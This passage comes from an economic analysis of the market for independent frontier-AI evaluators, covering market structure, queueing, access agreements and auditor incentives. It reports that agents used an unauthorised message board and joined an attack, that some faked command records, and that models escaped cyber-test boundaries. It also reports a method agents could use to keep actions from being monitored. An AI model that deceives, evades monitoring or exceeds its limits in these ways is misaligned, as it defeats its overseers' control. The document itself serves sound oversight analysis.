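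More organisations than that already examine frontier developers, because donors, investors and taxpayers cover much of their fixed costs. If the evaluators had to rely on audit fees alone, some would probably close, merge or move into other products. Apollo Research has already started selling monitoring software to a wider market.

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture could raise or lower these figures. If sellers with a fixed cost of $4 million each could compete for $200 million a year, the market would support seven of them. But Anthropic has chosen its partner, and rivals may have to match Accenture's own investment. If an auditor had to spend $200 million a year before it took on any work, total spending would have to reach $800 million a year to support two auditors. This is an extreme case, since much of Accenture's money will presumably pay for staff whose number depends on the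 amount of work.

The market can support more sellers than the formula suggests because evaluators specialise. Expertise in biology is of little use in testing whether a monitor catches a deceptive agent, so biological evaluations and monitor tests are separate markets, each with its own S and F. A developer may deal with eight evaluators but find only one or two that can do any particular job.

### Will a few firms take most of the market?

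The formula holds the fixed cost F constant, so a growing market attracts more sellers. Sutton was mainly interested in industries where sellers compete by spending more on quality or reputation, so that F rises as the market grows. If spending in the invented example rises from $100 million to $400 million and the fixed cost rises from $4 million to $16 million, the number of sellers stays at five and each becomes four times larger.

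Security is the most obvious fixed cost for an evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems during the year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and others later probed its public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR investigated and concluded that neither group had reached sensitive information. An evaluator that holds unreleased models or developers' secrets is a more valuable target, and it needs much the same defences whether it has two clients or twenty. A hypothetical security budget of $1 million a year would be 5% of income for an evaluator with an annual income of $20 million, but 50% for one with $2 million.

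Established evaluators also benefit from their reputations. An evaluation is a credence good, meaning the buyer can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Buyers and the public therefore rely on the evaluator's record, which a newcomer lacks. METR, for example, has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Private test sets have a similar effect. Vals AI keeps its questions secret, so outsiders can't check them and have to trust the company. An established tester can compare a new model with its records of older ones, while a new competitor would have to pay to test the older models as well.

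This advantage doesn't last long, however. Krishnan (2026), who runs Vals AI, wrote in *Series A*, the company's funding announcement, that models now master old benchmarks within months. Each time that happens, the established firm also has to build a new test, so a newcomer can compete on more equal terms. Free software such as METR's Hawk and the UK institute's Inspect also lowers the cost of entry.

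Rules meant to raise quality can reduce the number of sellers. The UK roadmap warns that certifying assurance firms' methods could be too slow and expensive for small firms, and it cites cybersecurity, where certification took six months to a year on average. In the formula, doubling the fixed cost F cuts the number of sellers by about 30%.

The evidence on how many sellers the market can support is mixed and differs by type of work. A few large organisations seem likely to end up doing the audits that need deep access to a frontier developer, because security and reputation matter most for those audits. Benchmarks, specialised red-teaming and services for smaller developers could support many more sellers.

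### What happened in company accounting

Company accounting has a similar divide. Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit nearly all large listed companies. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office found that these firms audited 98% of American public companies with annual revenues above $1 billion, but only about a fifth of those with revenues under $100 million. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2019 that the same four firms carried out 97% of the audits of the 350 largest listed companies.

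Mergers reduced the eight large audit firms to six in 1989 and five in 1998, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four. The Government Accountability Office found that smaller firms lacked the staff, technical expertise and international reach to audit the biggest companies, and struggled to establish a reputation with them. An evaluator with 30 employees faces similar difficulties with a frontier developer.

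Linda DeAngelo gave a reason to expect better work from large auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). An auditor that hides a problem to keep one client risks losing its others if the truth comes out, so an auditor with many clients has more to lose. As a simplified version, suppose an auditor has k clients of equal value. Let p be the chance that somebody discovers the concealment, and d the share of the other clients that would then leave. Honesty pays if:

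p × d × (k − 1) > 1

If p is 20% and d is 50%, the auditor needs at least 12 clients, which is more than the number of frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were six of those developers would have an incentive to be honest only if p × d were above 20%. Even if discovery drove away every other client, the chance of discovery would have to be above 20%. So the argument for large auditors is weaker in frontier AI than in accounting, unless the auditor has plenty of other business that depends on its reputation.

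Evidence from accounting partly supports the argument. Many studies have found that clients of the largest audit firms have more reliable accounts, but large auditors may simply attract better-run companies. In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang compared similar companies with large and smaller auditors, and the difference largely disappeared. DeFond, Erkens and Zhang replied in 2017 that this result depended on how the researchers matched the companies. They tried many randomly chosen ways of matching, and most showed better audit quality at the large firms on most measures.

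Given the later study, large auditors more likely than not have a modest advantage. But the study compares large firms with small ones, so it doesn't show that a market with four large firms produces better audits than one with eight.

### Lower cost or more than one method

A market with fewer sellers would have lower fixed costs. In the hypothetical market, five sellers have combined fixed costs of $20 million a year, while a single seller would have only $4 million. Total spending would fall by 16% if that seller passed the saving on. But it might keep the money, because developers required to have an outside audit could not go elsewhere.

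The larger drawback of concentration is that fewer people look for problems in different ways. Suppose one evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. Adding a second evaluator with the same chance, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, raises the chance that at least one of them finds it to 84%. If both use the same tests, the chance stays at 60% and the second evaluation adds nothing. With independent methods, a second evaluation that costs $2 million is worth buying if missing the flaw would do more than about $8.3 million of damage. These figures are invented, but a dangerous frontier model could do far more damage than that.

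Existing evaluators use different methods. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, and relied more on real incidents and information from inside the companies. Apollo Research still considers evaluation campaigns central to its research, and wants tests that range from quick checks to fully realistic scenarios. Merging the two would save money on security and administration, but managers would be tempted to settle on one approach. Nobody yet knows which is better at detecting a model that hides its intentions.

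Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Requiring every developer to use two evaluators would not be enough if both ran the same tests. Evaluators could share things that don't affect their conclusions, such as secure facilities and software, and still design their tests separately. Sharing would lower each evaluator's fixed cost, F, so the same spending would support more sellers.

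OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a separate subject, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This gives OpenAI a wider range of expertise than one large auditor would, but only one outside team will check the answer to most questions.

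## Why is outside evaluation in short supply?

A developer that wants a second outside team to check its work may not find one. Four things limit how much evaluation outsiders can do: the number of qualified people, the access developers grant, the time available before a release, and the security an evaluator needs to handle confidential information.

Every evaluation needs all four inputs, so the scarcest one limits how many an evaluator can complete. Suppose an evaluator has enough staff for twelve evaluations a year, secure systems for eight and access agreements for four (invented figures). It can complete only four, and doubling its staff would not raise that number. If developers then offer eight more agreements, it can complete eight, the most its secure systems can handle.

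### The four limits

Qualified people are scarce partly because the methods are immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Recruits therefore have no settled method to learn and must pick up much of the job from experienced colleagues. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to be able to recognise when a test has failed, for example because the model was only pretending to be aligned.

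Outside evaluators depend on the developer's consent for access. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Publication is a difficult issue because the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about a model's risks.

Evaluators have little time because an evaluation can influence a release only if it finishes before the release. METR's standard test of a new model takes at least one to two weeks, and reviews of a company's reasoning take longer. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its two reviews of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews appeared roughly two to three months after the reports, although negotiation and redaction may have taken up some of that time.

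Security for an evaluator involves preventing theft and containing the models it tests. METR (2026) restricts most of its services to approved devices, limits which programs its computers can run, and lets researchers see records only from models they have permission to study. Containing the models is a newer problem. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. As models get better at hacking, an evaluator needs stronger containment to run the same kind of test.

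Working on the developer's premises removes some of this burden, but it also gives the developer more control over what the evaluator sees.

### How a queue forms

A shortage normally raises the price, which discourages some buyers and attracts new sellers. METR and the government institutes charge developers nothing, so the price can't rise to limit demand for their time. Developers also can't easily switch to another evaluator, because evaluators specialise.

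Queueing theory shows how quickly delays grow when a team is nearly fully booked. Let λ be the average number of requests per month and μ the average number of engagements that the team can finish per month. The mean time from request to completion is:

1/(μ − λ)

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that the length of jobs varies widely (following an exponential distribution), and that one team takes jobs in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that λ is smaller than μ. For a hypothetical team that finishes one engagement a month on average:

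| Load (λ/μ) | Mean wait before work starts | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 month | 2 months |
| 75% | 3 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 9 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 19 months | 20 months |

At 90% load, the team is idle a tenth of the time, yet the average developer waits nine months for the team to start work. The wait is long because the team can't use a quiet month to work on requests that haven't arrived, and one long job delays everyone behind it.

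If demand stays the same, adding a second team of the same kind cuts the average time from ten months to about 1.3. Even if demand doubles, two teams that share one queue take 5.3 months on average. This is an economy of scale, but specialists get it only if they can do one another's work. Standardising the work would also help. If every job took exactly a month, the average time for a single team at 90% load would fall to 5.5 months.

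Requests for evaluation tend to arrive in clusters rather than at random. Developers often release competing models close together, and the six companies in the White House accord all have the same year-end deadline for hiring an auditor. If one team receives six requests on the same day and completes one a month, developers wait an average of 3.5 months for a result and the last waits six, even if the team has no work for the other six months of the year.

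Few developers would delay a model for that long. They are more likely to ask for a smaller test or release the model without one, so the shortage will appear mainly as shallow or missing evaluations.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture. Faculty, which is part of Accenture, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend.

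Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in independent evaluation, but Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so some of it may pay for other things. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly for now but wants public or pooled funds to pay in the long run, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive on either side.

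On 15 October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR and set out three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator can examine | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | – |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

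METR has six staff at Anthropic, with company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details when the need is strong enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

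Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR funds the work itself.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having published a pilot review of the previous one. After this review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

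Accenture did not get the deepest access, despite its large budget. In September, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but a month later METR was the only organisation in the top tier. Reuters reported that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations.

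| Assessor | Team or length | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | A first phase covering one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
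| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own software | Findings as the work goes on |

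In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. The two organizations have provisionally agreed to a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed publication rules, as thezvi recounts. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

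METR takes no payment, as usual. OpenAI is supplying Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power, but it is less clear whether OpenAI also pays them or Goodfire for their time.

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team.

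OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

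These terms fall short of employee-like access, as the critics say. An employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question and follow up on the answer, whereas Apollo's staff need permission to talk to anyone who isn't on the list. The agreements may still produce useful findings on the subjects they cover. But thezvi points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and he considers checking this an evaluator's main job.

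### Six days at OpenAI

Such terms had already limited the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the three investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

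About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then significantly expanded and revised their report.

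Three people could not read all this in six days, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify it. One search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of commands they ran, but it missed several others, including one from the agent that had set up the message board. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the experiments under investigation, so the team was partly relying on it to sort evidence about its own behavior.

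OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. The investigators' time would have been worth about $17,000, assuming eight-hour days and the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their experts. The investigators also depended on OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute and to turn off safeguards that had blocked some of the analysis.

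OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by the substance. An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get its next assignment has a reason to be tactful even when it isn't paid.

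According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Is access scarcer than skill?

In 2024, people at the developers and the evaluators argued about which limit mattered most. In an online discussion, an Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party that could then carry out a proper audit. A METR commenter conceded that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice, but argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR's account of its position, listed both access and hiring among the things that would decide whether it could do more.

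The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the METR commenter. In March, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. CNA reported that the two researchers METR and Redwood Research sent to OpenAI in the summer found several more, including a method agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. One or two outsiders could find serious flaws within weeks of getting access, so a lack of skill was not the main obstacle.

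The Hugging Face investigation points the same way. The same three people produced a much better report after OpenAI gave them more data.

Limits on publication also reduce what the public learns from skilled evaluators' work. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

In METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, however, a skilled reader could add a lot without working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusions. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. Many people at Anthropic could have noticed these weaknesses, so the review's value came from METR's independence as well as its skill.

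Once a developer grants deep access, the number of evaluators becomes the next limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and wants their number to grow as models become more capable.

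METR could not easily repeat the arrangement everywhere. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and teams of six at six developers would take up 36 of them. Anthropic's rules also make it harder to share staff, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects secrets, but it means a busy team can't briefly borrow a colleague.

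So the METR commenter's view still fits OpenAI, where evaluators wanted to examine more than their agreements cover. At Anthropic, the number of people is now probably the tighter limit, at least for METR.

### Experts who own shares

The people who know most about how frontier developers work have often been employed by one, and may have received part of their pay in shares. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. This is reasonable because a shareholder could lose money by reporting a serious problem, but it excludes some of the best-qualified people.

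The number of experts a shareholding rule excludes depends on how strict it is. Suppose there are four frontier developers and 300 qualified experts. Fifty experts hold shares in each developer, none hold shares in more than one, and the other 100 hold no shares in any of them. If evaluators can't hold shares in the company they examine, 250 experts are eligible for any one job. If they can't hold shares in any frontier developer, only 100 are. A good argument for the stricter rule is that an evaluator with shares in a rival could gain from a damaging report.

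Experts could sell their shares, but a private company may restrict sales, and an owner who expects the price to rise will be reluctant to sell. Somebody with $2 million of shares who expects them to double would give up an expected $2 million by selling now. A nonprofit evaluator can rarely match that with a salary, and it has no shares to offer. It could still use some of the knowledge of experts with conflicts of interest by having them write tests or train staff while others judge the results.

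### How quickly could supply grow?

Access could grow fastest, since a developer can grant it by changing an agreement. Anthropic's position became more open during its negotiations with METR, a person familiar with them told Reuters, and the final terms ruled out a veto. The day before Anthropic announced the terms, METR proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These changes wouldn't require a new workforce, but they would take up developers' staff time. For example, the Hugging Face investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during a busy period.

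METR's $71 million and the billions that Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend can pay for computing and security fairly quickly, but increasing the supply of experienced evaluators will take longer. Hiring one from another organisation only moves the shortage there. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, but most have no relevant experience. Faculty's 400 or so AI specialists are a better guide to what Accenture can offer soon, and many of them will need training for this work.

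Training temporarily reduces supply. In a hypothetical team, six experienced evaluators each spend a quarter of the year teaching one trainee. If the trainees produce nothing useful until the second year, the team loses 1.5 person-years of work in the first. Once all six trainees are fully productive, they make up the loss in three months, so the team recovers the lost work 15 months after training starts. A team with a full queue may therefore put off hiring even when it has the money.

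Automation can help sooner with reading logs, running tests and repeating routine checks. It helps less with judgement, which evaluators lack most, and a person has to check every doubtful result. Better models should reduce the errors that Greenblatt described, but they will also let developers run more agents, which will give evaluators more to read.

None of this will add many experienced evaluators before the accord's deadline. The six companies will mostly have to choose from evaluators who already have other work, or accept auditors who are new to frontier AI.

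## Who pays the evaluator, and does that bias the findings?

Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they judge tend to be lenient, according to evidence from pollution audits and, less clearly, from credit ratings. AI evaluation is too new for a comparable test. METR and the government institutes avoid this arrangement by not charging developers, but they depend on other funders, and developers still decide which evaluators get access.

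### A service its users can't check

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term **credence good** in 1973 for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying it. Car repair is a common example, because few drivers know whether a part needed replacing.

An audit is a credence good because a clean report could mean either that the developer's safeguards work or that the auditor missed a problem. A disaster would show that the auditor was wrong, but a year without one wouldn't rule out a missed problem.

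Unlike dishonest car repair, which cheats the customer, a lenient audit can suit both the developer that buys it and the auditor that sells it. It does so at the expense of the public, business customers and governments, who rely on the audit but have no say in the contract. The auditor can produce a lenient report without lying, by choosing an easier test, stopping its search sooner or describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

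Competition normally helps buyers, but a developer buying an evaluation may want a lenient one. Even if every evaluator is honest, a developer can mislead the public by commissioning several reports and publishing only the most favourable. Suppose, as in an earlier invented example, that each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Evaluators hired | Chance the public learns of the flaw if all reports appear | Chance if the developer publishes only the most favourable |
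|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 36% |
| 3 | 94% | 22% |

A second evaluator improves the odds of an unbiased finding only if the developer can't suppress its report. Listing every engagement in a public register before the work starts would remove most of this problem. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

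Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, offer some evidence on how competition affects evaluators. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American market until a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings then rose, became worse at predicting default, and matched bond prices less closely. Other changes in the market could explain part of this.

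### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original scheme, a plant hired and paid an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports.

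Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
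- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Plants in the comparison group kept the old system. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

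| Outcome | Under the old system | Effect of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | Down by 23 percentage points, or 80% |
| Understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | Reduced by about 70% |
| Actual pollution | – | Down by 0.21 standard deviations |
| Readings actually within the limit | 57% | Up by 2.7 points, which is not statistically significant |

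Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports, because the same firms did the audits under both.

The effect on pollution is less certain. It came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Cleaner plants probably did little in response to accurate reports because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit.

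The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could keep a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked the work, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

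They roughly estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 of benefits, mostly from cleaner water and air. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee. So a company can pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

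### The mixed evidence from credit ratings

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in 1974. Researchers can therefore compare the two agencies over the four years when only Moody's depended on issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

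Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the ratings of issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of investor-paid agencies. This may be because paying clients share more information. If so, the higher ratings that Jiang and colleagues found could partly reflect better knowledge of the issuers. AI developers may likewise be more open with a firm they have hired.

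The evidence of bias is stronger for complicated products. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) examined securities built from mortgages and other loans. It found that rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after adjusting for credit risk and differences between issuers. This advantage was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. Auditing a frontier developer is more like rating a complex deal than rating an ordinary corporate bond, because outsiders are less able to check the result.

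Making users pay doesn't guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors tend to suit those investors' existing holdings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a doubtful rating.

### What carries over to AI

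The same basic conflict exists in AI evaluation. A developer that chooses its evaluator can drop one that causes trouble by refusing further access, even if the evaluator is unpaid, like METR. In Gujarat's new system, a plant could not dismiss its auditor. To give AI evaluators the same protection, someone other than the developer would have to control both access and payment.

The warning about low prices also applies here. If a firm offered an AAL-1 audit, the shallowest kind, for $100,000, it would be charging a third of the lowest estimate. At $119 an hour, that would pay for only about 840 hours of expert time. The firm might be unusually efficient, but a buyer who wanted accurate findings would ask which tests it planned to leave out.

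Having a second team re-check some audits would be affordable. Repeating one audit in five would add at most about 20% to the total cost, and repeating only selected tests would add less. Re-checks would work best for benchmark scores, because the second team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model, and less well for judgements such as whether a model is hiding its intentions, on which two competent teams might honestly disagree. Paying evaluators a bonus for accuracy would be a mistake when nobody knows the right answer, because it would give them a reason to agree with whoever did the checking.

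Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a frontier developer may find only one or two organisations able to do a particular job. An outside body could still choose the evaluator, but the choice would hardly be random. Learning a developer's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client is expensive.

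### How many clients make an evaluator independent?

One simple protection is to limit how much of an evaluator's revenue can come from any one client, as accounting does. The international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards if a listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, and British rules bar a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly provides more than 10%.

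If no client can supply more than a share s of revenue, the smallest possible number of clients is:

n ≥ 1/s

If no client may provide more than 15% of an evaluator's revenue, the evaluator needs at least seven equal clients. With a 10% limit, it needs ten. An evaluator that worked only for the six leading developers would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds both limits.

Other income can make up the difference. Suppose that k developers each pay D a year. Total revenue must be at least D/s to keep each payment within the limit, so the other income must be at least:

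D/s − kD

The table again assumes $5 million a year from each developer.

| Frontier developers paying $5 million each | Other income needed under a 15% limit | Other income needed under a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.3 million | $45 million |
| 3 | $18.3 million | $35 million |
| 6 | $3.3 million | $20 million |

A strict limit on the share of revenue an evaluator can get from one client would be hardest on a new evaluator offered one large contract, because it would have to find several times as much money elsewhere before it could accept. The limit would therefore protect established firms from competition. A regulator could reduce this effect by phasing the limit in over an evaluator's first few years.

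An evaluator's other income could come from banks and hospitals that want their AI systems tested, from insurers, or from smaller developers. But selling other services to the same developer makes the conflict of interest worse. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Rating agencies have a similar conflict. Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*.

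A very large firm can easily pass a test based on the share of its revenue that comes from one client. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the total. Yet the Accenture team working inside Anthropic might depend entirely on that contract. A useful limit would apply to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to the whole company.

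An evaluator that limits how much of its revenue comes from any one client can still find it hard to lose one. With seven equal clients and a 10% profit margin, it would lose money if one left and it couldn't cut its costs. Revenue limits help most when contracts also run for several years and the developer can't end them early because of a bad report.

### Ways to pay

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, signed by more than 100 people, sets no limit on an evaluator's revenue from one client. It does set conditions on ownership, other business and payment. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have funding arrangements that leave them confident they will be paid even if their conclusions are unflattering. Several arrangements could meet that last condition, each with different drawbacks.

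| Arrangement | Independence from the developer | Speed | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Weak | Fast | The developer |
| Philanthropy | Better, depending on the donors | Fast once the money has arrived | Donors |
| A levy on developers, pooled in a fund that chooses the evaluator | Strong if developers can't withdraw | Slow to set up | Developers, in proportion to their spending |
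| Government budget | Strong, but open to political pressure | Often slow | Taxpayers |
| An outside body assigns the auditor and the developer pays a fixed fee | Strong if the fee covers the work | Slow to set up | The developer |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has compared the five in AI.

Direct payment by developers is the only arrangement that can expand within weeks, so it is likely to dominate while companies rush to meet the White House deadline. Even Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, would prefer pooled or public money in the long run.

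A pooled levy is the most developed alternative. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year, and six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million. That is two to ten times the cost of six continuous audits at $5 million each, so the fund could also pay for re-checks and new tests. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for evaluators and rotate evaluators between companies.

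The plan's main weakness is that contributions to the fund start out voluntary. If six developers contribute equally, each provides 17% of the money, the same share as if it paid the evaluator directly. Pooling the money stops a developer from choosing its evaluator, but a developer angered by a report could still threaten to leave the fund unless contributions were compulsory.

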